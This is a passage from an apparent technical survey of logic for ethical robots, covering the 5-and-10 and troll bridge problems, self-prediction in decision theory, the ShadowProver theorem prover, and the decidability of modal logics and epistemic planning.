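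*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* presents a similar proof and questions whether it is valid. Line 2 needs checking because it isn't a law of logic but depends on the agent being programmed to act on such a proof when it finds one. A discussion of *pitfalls with proofs* relies on the same condition, since only an agent that would act on the proof is vulnerable to it. For the agent described here, line 2 and the rest of the argument are correct, and F is true.

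The agent goes wrong afterwards, when it uses F to compare its options. "If I take the 10, I get nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent can also prove from the terms of the offer that "If I take the 10, I get 10 dollars." Together, the two conditionals imply only that it doesn't take the 10. To choose well, it needs to know what it *would* get if it took the 10, and an ordinary if-then sentence doesn't provide that. An agent that searched first for a proof that the 10 is better would find a mirror-image proof in which the 5 is worth nothing, and would take the 10 for an equally bad reason.

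### Repairs

The most direct repair is to treat the choice as an input. The designer removes the part of the agent's description of the world that determines its choice, sets the choice to 5 and then to 10, and calculates the payoff each time. The payoffs are 5 dollars and 10 dollars. This method works well if the choice enters the description at only one point. But if a second robot runs the same program and the payoff depends on both robots, the designer has to decide whether to change the second robot's choice along with the first, and the rules of logic don't settle this.

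Another repair has the agent first search for a proof that it will *not* take a certain option, and take that option if it finds one. If the system proved "I don't take the 10," the agent would take the 10. The system could verify this by following the program, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no such proof. It has no proof of F either, because F and the terms of the offer together imply that the agent doesn't take the 10. The search for F fails, and the agent takes the 10.

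*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma between obeying and defying such proofs. An agent that obeys them can fall for arguments like the one about the 5 dollars, and one that defies them has trouble with the troll bridge problem. In a simple version of that problem, a robot wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the robot crosses and the robot's proof system is inconsistent. The system is consistent, so the bridge is safe. Let S be "If I cross, the bridge blows up."

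1. Suppose that S is provable, and that I cross anyway.
2. I would do that only if I had also found a proof that I don't cross, which I then defied, or a proof that crossing is safe.
3. In the first case the system proves both that I cross and that I don't. In the second it proves that crossing is safe and that it is not, which implies that I don't cross, although I do. Either way, the system is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge.
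4. So if S is provable, S is true, and by Löb's theorem S is provable.

The robot stays where it is. The rule of defiance doesn't help, because the robot has no proof that it won't cross. To get one, it would have to prove that its own system is consistent.

### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers had already argued that an agent shouldn't predict a choice it is still making. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn proposed that a decision theory should assign no probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi's slogan for a similar view was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

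One argument for the view is based on bets. We can often measure how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they would bet on it. But if we offer the agent 20 dollars for correctly betting that it will take the 5, it can accept the bet and take the 5 in order to win. The bet has then changed the choice, so it doesn't measure what the agent expected before the offer.

Levi also argued that an option is open to an agent only if the agent isn't certain that it will reject that option. If an agent is certain that it will choose the best option and knows which one is best, the other options are no longer open to it, so it has nothing left to choose. The five-and-ten problem fits this description, since F rules out taking the 10 before the agent has considered what the 10 is worth. The rule of defiance implements Levi's condition in a program by ensuring that a consistent agent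 never proves in advance that it will reject an option.

James Joyce and Alan Hájek defend self-prediction. The argument from bets shows that betting is a poor way to measure beliefs about one's own choices, not that there are no such beliefs. A regular customer can be 95 per cent confident that she will order the usual dish while she is still reading the menu. Levi's argument about open options is strongest against certainty, and she isn't certain. Some decision theories require such probabilities. They evaluate an option by the expected payoff *given that* the agent takes it, which is undefined, on the usual definition, if the probability of taking it is zero.

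Predictions can still lead an agent to choose badly even when they are uncertain. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that makes each choice separately may press red because it expects its other choice to be red, which makes the expectation correct.

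Forbidding self-prediction also has a drawback for programs that it doesn't have for people. Suppose each of two delivery robots helps the other unload if and only if it can prove that the other will help. If it is provable that both will help, each robot finds the proof and helps. So by Löb's theorem, it is provable that both will help, and they do. Bárász, Christiano and others used this argument in 2014 to design programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The proof is about both robots' choices, so a robot that isn't allowed to reason about its own choice can't use it.

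A complete ban would also prevent robot 7 from approving robot 8, because whatever robot 7 proves about how robot 8 uses T applies to robot 7's own present decision too. The separately choosing agents in *Understanding Trust* suggest a narrower restriction. They know the rule they choose by but don't have to know which act it will select. Demski and colleagues note that "given that I do a" is then neither contradictory nor trivial for the agent, so the agent can still compare its options.

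## What provers and planners can compute

A robot with ten seconds before the trolley arrives must be able to derive its conclusion in that time, not just express it in its logic.

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always ends with the right answer, yes or no. Whether a conclusion follows from premises in first-order logic is only semi-decidable. A systematic search eventually finds a proof if the conclusion follows, but may run forever if it doesn't, and no algorithm can tell in every case which will happen. Even a decidable problem can take more time to solve than the robot has.

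### How ShadowProver searches

Good provers for first-order logic already exist, and ShadowProver, the RAIR Lab's prover for the deontic cognitive event calculus, uses one of them. It replaces each modal formula with a single letter, which RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* calls the formula's shadow. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord rejected two simpler methods. Turning the operators K, B and O (knowledge, belief and obligation) into ordinary predicates is fast but leads to contradictions, and describing all the modal rules inside first-order logic is accurate but can be slow.

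An example shows the procedure. Robot r has operators for belief (B), obligation (O) and goals (G). Leaving out times, the premises are:

- B(r, injured): the robot believes that somebody is injured.
- B(r, O(r, injured, help)): it believes that it ought to help if somebody is injured.
- G(r, help) → light: if it has the goal of helping, its warning light goes on.

Does the light go on?

1. The program replaces the modal formulas with letters. The premises become X, Y and Z → light.
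2. The first-order prover tries to derive "light" from these and fails.
3. The program applies the modal rules to the original formulas. Under one rule, an agent that believes it has a duty in certain circumstances, and believes that it is in those circumstances, has the corresponding goal. This adds G(r, help).
4. The program replaces the formulas with letters again, which turns the new premise into Z. The first-order prover derives "light" from Z and Z → light.

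If the modal rules add nothing new, the program reports failure. If they keep adding formulas, it may never stop.

The first-order prover receives each belief as a single letter, so it can't swap names inside a belief. "The robot believes that the night-shift robot is leaking" and "the robot believes that robot 7 is leaking" become two unrelated letters, even if robot 7 is the night-shift robot.

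The same feature can hide a connection that the prover needs. Suppose a rule requires the robot to call a nurse to every patient x whom it believes to be injured. If it believes that Jones is injured, it should call a nurse to Jones. But "the robot believes that x is injured" and "the robot believes that Jones is injured" are different formulas, so they get different letters, and neither of Govindarajulu and colleagues' two modal rules connects them. As printed, their algorithm would report failure. The software may handle such cases with a step that the sketch omits, but the gap matters because ethical rules often have the form "for every person x".

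### What has changed since 2019

The 2019 algorithm doesn't cover the first-person terms that Govindarajulu and colleagues require. They also left open whether it is sound (proves only what the rules allow) and complete (proves everything the rules allow).

Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024), in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, use ShadowProver with a larger version of the calculus, but they treat soundness and completeness as beyond the paper's scope. The first-person star occurs in their grammar for obligations and in the rule that leads from intending an act to perceiving oneself do it. However, their list of sorts no longer includes Self, and none of their functions turns an agent a into a\*. The language therefore has a place for "I" but doesn't define it. (Their table of rules does correct both of the misprints in the earlier tables.)

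They also report progress on quantifiers. In one example, David knows that some properties are scary and that any dog with a scary property is scary. He knows that prominent muscles and long incisors are two such properties, and he sees that Rover has both. ShadowProver finds the argument that Rover is scary, which requires quantification over properties. The 2017 version of the calculus had no quantifiers over formulas, but the family of logics that Bringsjord and colleagues now describe can also ascribe properties to formulas. This could bring back paradoxes like the knower paradox, and the paper omits the kind of proof that would rule them out.

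Bringsjord and colleagues accept that the general problem is undecidable and set a time limit on each search. None of the searches in their three case studies came near the limit. They also say that many of their questions aren't semi-decidable, because second-order logic isn't. But that result about second-order logic concerns what is true in every model, and they reject models as an account of meaning. The deontic cognitive event calculus has a fixed set of checkable rules, so a program can list all its finite proofs, which makes provability in the calculus semi-decidable. This argument doesn't cover their second calculus, for uncertain beliefs, because some of its rules apply only when something is *not* provable.

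A designer who sets a time limit must also decide what the robot does if time runs out before it finds a proof. The robot will stand still if it needs a proof that an act is permissible before acting, and will go ahead if only a proof that the act is forbidden would stop it. In the trolley case, either default can lead to a death.

Bringsjord and colleagues dispute the common view that more expressive logics are harder to compute with, citing a theorem by Gödel. It shows that some statements with enormously long proofs in first-order logic have short ones in second-order logic, and that the same happens at each higher order. This is a good reason to want a richer language, but the theorem is about the length of proofs, not the time it takes to find them. A richer language also gives the program more formulas to try.

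### Quantifiers inside and outside knowledge

First-order logic is decidable if it contains only one-place predicates, such as "is shut" or "is a door", and no relations, such as "is on top of". In 1962, Saul Kripke showed that adding a modal operator to this restricted logic makes it undecidable, even with only two predicates.

The operator lets us describe relations. To record which patient infected which, we add a world for each such pair that the robot can't rule out, in which only the first patient is "a source" and only the second is "a victim". "x infected y" then becomes "for all the robot knows, x is a source and y is a victim". We can encode any two-place relation this way, and first-order logic with such a relation is undecidable.

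The trick needs a modal operator in front of a formula with two free variables, x and y. Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev therefore studied *monodic* formulas, in which an operator may apply only to a formula with at most one free variable. Many of the resulting logics are decidable if the first-order part also comes from a suitable decidable fragment. "There is a number that the robot knows to be the combination" is monodic, because only the number is a free variable in the formula that "the robot knows" applies to. "For every key there is a drawer that the robot knows the key opens" breaks the restriction, because the key and the drawer are both free variables in that formula.

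The monodic restriction doesn't make the deontic cognitive event calculus decidable. In this calculus, the event calculus axioms are common knowledge, and they satisfy the restriction because they have no free variables. But the central axiom relates an event, a fact and two times, which puts it outside the usual decidable fragments even without modal operators.

Wolter showed in 2000 that first-order logic with a common knowledge operator isn't even semi-decidable, so no list of axioms and rules yields all its valid formulas. This holds even if the first-order vocabulary consists only of names and the equals sign. The result concerns validity in possible-worlds models, so ShadowProver could still be complete in the weaker sense of finding whatever its own rules can prove.

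Designers who don't need quantifiers can choose a decidable logic, so that their prover is certain to finish. Furbach and colleagues did this when they translated the example of the two hospital robots into a description logic, a language for classifying things. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives complete rules and a decision procedure for logics that combine obligation with the choices of several agents. The procedure checks for loops so that a search can't repeat itself forever.

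### Planning with other people's beliefs

Epistemic planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads to a desired state of knowledge. For example, the goal may be for robot 8 to learn where the key is without the visitor learning it. Much of this work uses dynamic epistemic logic, in which an action is a set of possible events and a record of which events each agent can tell apart. Each event has a precondition and may change facts.

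After an action, each world is a pair of an old world and an event whose precondition was true in that world. In the pair (w, e), an agent considers (v, f) possible if it considered v possible in w and considers f possible when e occurs.

This is enough for the false-belief test that psychologists give to children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child must say where Sally will look. The action has two events, "Anne moves the marble" and "nothing happens". The robot saw the move, so it considers only the first event possible, while Sally considers only the second possible. Applying the two events to the one old world gives two new worlds. The marble is in the box in the actual world and in the basket in the other. In the actual world, Sally considers only the other world possible, so the robot can conclude that she believes the marble is in the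 basket.

Lasse Dissing and Thomas Bolander put such a system on a humanoid robot in 2020. Neural networks turned what the robot perceived into actions in the logic. The robot passed a fairly general class of false-belief tests with people, including some that involved beliefs about beliefs. It could also recognize what a person didn't know and offer the information they needed. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) applies the same logic to tasks that a robot and a person share, and builds on an earlier planner that determines whether a person's false belief would harm the task.

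Sally's story needs only two worlds, but the number can grow quickly. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether lift 4 works, so it starts with two worlds. A nurse then visits ten patients behind a curtain and may or may not give each one a tablet. Every visit pairs each world with two possible events, so there are 4 worlds after the first visit, 8 after the second and 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 after the tenth. Ten more visits would bring the total to over two million.

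Planners slow this growth by merging worlds that satisfy exactly the same formulas. If the nurse only hums or doesn't hum at each bed, and the language has no word for humming, two worlds are enough throughout. Merging doesn't reduce the 2,048 worlds in the tablet example, because any two of them differ in some fact.

### When no algorithm can find out whether a plan exists

Bolander and Mikkel Andersen proved in 2011 that epistemic planning is undecidable in general. Guillaume Aucher and Bolander strengthened the result in 2013. Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) explains that the problem is undecidable even with only two agents, no common knowledge, and no actions that change facts.

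Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proves that the problem is undecidable when preconditions have at most one level of knowledge and actions change no facts, a case that had remained open. "Robot 8 does not know where the key is" is such a precondition. The table combines this result with an earlier one.

| Agents | Preconditions | Can actions change facts? | Is there an algorithm? |
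|---|---|---|---|
| any number | plain facts | yes, under conditions that are also plain facts | yes |
| one, with axiom 5 | at most one level of knowledge | no | yes (the problem is NP-complete) |
| one, without axiom 5 | at most one level of knowledge | no | no |
| two or more | at most one level of knowledge | no | no |

The proof uses a tile puzzle that Emil Post showed to be undecidable. Each tile has one string of digits at the top and another at the bottom, and we may use each tile as often as we like. The goal is to lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom rows match. For example, the tiles 1/10 and 01/1, laid in that order, give 101 in both rows. Achilleos turns any such puzzle into a planning problem. In the first stage, actions add tiles, and two chains of worlds record the top and bottom rows. In the second stage, actions remove matching digits from the ends of the chains.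 The plan succeeds only if both chains disappear. No algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, because it could then also solve every tile puzzle.

To represent the mistake of the robot with the stuck door sensor, we had to give up axiom 5 for knowledge. Without that axiom, even one robot's planning problem can encode the tile puzzle, so planning is undecidable. With axioms T, 4 and 5, actions that change no facts can only remove worlds, so no plan needs more steps than there are worlds at the start. Belief usually keeps axiom 5, so planning stays decidable for a robot whose problem mentions only its own beliefs.

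A particular robot may still be able to solve its own planning problem. Designers can limit the length of plans, or allow only actions whose events have preconditions that exclude each other. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) adds quantifiers. The general problem remains undecidable, but planning stays decidable when preconditions contain no modal operators.

*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (2023) restricts the logic instead of the actions. In its basic form, the approach adds an axiom that if robot A knows that robot B knows something, then B knows that A knows it. A planner that uses this axiom can't represent the broken-lift example once B has received A's confirmation, because A doesn't know that the confirmation arrived, and such doubt is a common reason for sending another message.

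### Planners that stop at a fixed depth

Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, limit how deeply the planner itself can nest attitudes. They illustrate their models with a puzzle. Anne and Bob get two consecutive numbers between 0 and 5, and each sees only their own. Say that Anne has 3 and Bob has 4. Bob can't rule out that Anne has 5. Anne can't rule out that Bob has 2, and if he did, he couldn't rule out that she has 1. The possible worlds form a chain, with Anne's number first:

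(5, 4) – **(3, 4)** – (3, 2) – (1, 2) – (1, 0)

To evaluate a formula with at most b nested attitudes, the planner needs only the worlds within b steps of the actual one. With b = 1, it can discard the last two worlds.

Now suppose the goal is for Bob to know Anne's number, and the planner can announce "Anne does not know Bob's number." If Anne had 5, she would know that Bob has 4, so the announcement removes (5, 4). Bob then knows that Anne has 3. The goal contains only one level of knowledge, but the planner needs b = 2 to find this plan. With b = 1, the announcement uses up the only level because it is itself about knowledge, and the shortened model is no longer reliable enough to check the goal.

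The algorithm starts with b equal to the depth of the goal and raises b by one whenever the search fails. Bolander and colleagues prove that every plan it returns is correct and that it finds a plan if there is one. This is compatible with undecidability because the algorithm may raise b forever if there is no plan.

A fixed bound b guarantees an answer, but computing it may take a very long time. In the worst case, the time grows as a tower of b + 1 exponentials. For b = 1, it grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n reflects the size of the problem. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. The growth is much slower if the numbers of agents and basic facts stay small. Adults seldom go beyond three or four levels, so a robot that works with people probably loses little from a low bound.

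### Conclusions that take time

A depth bound limits how deeply an agent can nest attitudes but not how many consequences it draws, so the agent is still logically omniscient. The rules of the deontic cognitive event calculus idealise agents in the same way, and in the 2024 version a conclusion can have the same timestamp as its premises.

Assuming that agents know everything that follows from what they know can be dangerous when a robot applies the assumption to people. Suppose a nurse knows that a patient is allergic to penicillin and knows that a certain drug is a form of penicillin, but hasn't put the two facts together. A robot that makes this assumption concludes that she knows the drug is unsafe for the patient, and so has no reason to warn her.

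Active logic, which Perlis and others developed at the University of Maryland, makes every inference take time. At time 0, a robot might believe that an alarm is sounding in room 3, that if it is sounding then the patient needs help, and that if the patient needs help then the robot should go there. At time 1 it adds the belief that the patient needs help, and at time 2 it adds the belief that it should go there. The knowledge base also contains the sentence Now(t), which changes at every step, so the robot can take into account how long it has been thinking.

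This gives the robot a practical way to handle contradictions. If it believes at one step both that the door is shut and that it isn't, it records the contradiction at the next step and stops carrying either sentence forward, rather than going on to believe everything. The awareness lists in Halpern and Rêgo's logic also prevent omniscience, but they determine only which conclusions an agent can reach, not when.

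Active logic draws every available one-step conclusion at once, so its knowledge base can grow explosively. *Diasynchronic Logic* (Brody and Perlis, 2022) proposes an agent that thinks one thought at a time. Possible conclusions wait in a buffer until a control process selects one. A thought takes several time steps to form, and the control process can change it as it forms.

In one example, a robot checks whether a room holds more than 10 people. It sees 8 people, then 1 more, then 3 more, and its thought develops from "8" to "9" to "12". At 12, it concludes that the room is over capacity and stops counting, although 15 more people arrive before the thought is finished.

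The same method can produce sentences that refer to themselves. To form "This sentence lasts 3 time steps," the agent starts with a blank in place of the number and calls a program that measures the sentence. A rule postpones the end of the sentence until the program returns a value. The program returns 3, the agent fills the blank, and the sentence is true. If a blank has no program to fill it, the sentence never ends, so a designer would need a time limit here too.

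These sentences are harmless because the agent determines a number by measuring, but Brody and Perlis don't show that every self-referential sentence in their language is harmless. They had not implemented the logic, and they consider it unlikely to be sound or complete. Incompleteness is partly intended, since an agent that selects its thoughts will ignore most of what follows from its beliefs. Unsoundness is more serious for a robot that acts on its conclusions.

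### From English to formulas

People state rules and reports in English, so someone has to translate them into logic before any of these provers can run. *ShZZaM* (Sutcliffe and Haroon, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models and automated theorem provers to translate English into typed first-order logic. That logic has sorts, as DCEC\* does, but no operators for knowledge, belief or duty, so the tool's performance isn't evidence of how well a language model would translate an ethical rule about intentions.

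Modal operators add ambiguities that a prover can't resolve by checking grammar and consistency. "Robot 7 believes that a patient is allergic to penicillin" can be read *de dicto* or *de re*. In "Robot 7 believes that it is leaking", "it" can mean "I myself" or the robot on the monitor. All four readings can be written as grammatical, consistent formulas, and a prover will reason correctly from whichever one it receives.

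A prover could still help by deriving consequences for a person to check. For example, the *de re* reading of the first sentence implies that there is a particular patient whom the robot believes to be allergic. A nurse who knows the robot has seen only a ward total would notice the mistake at once.
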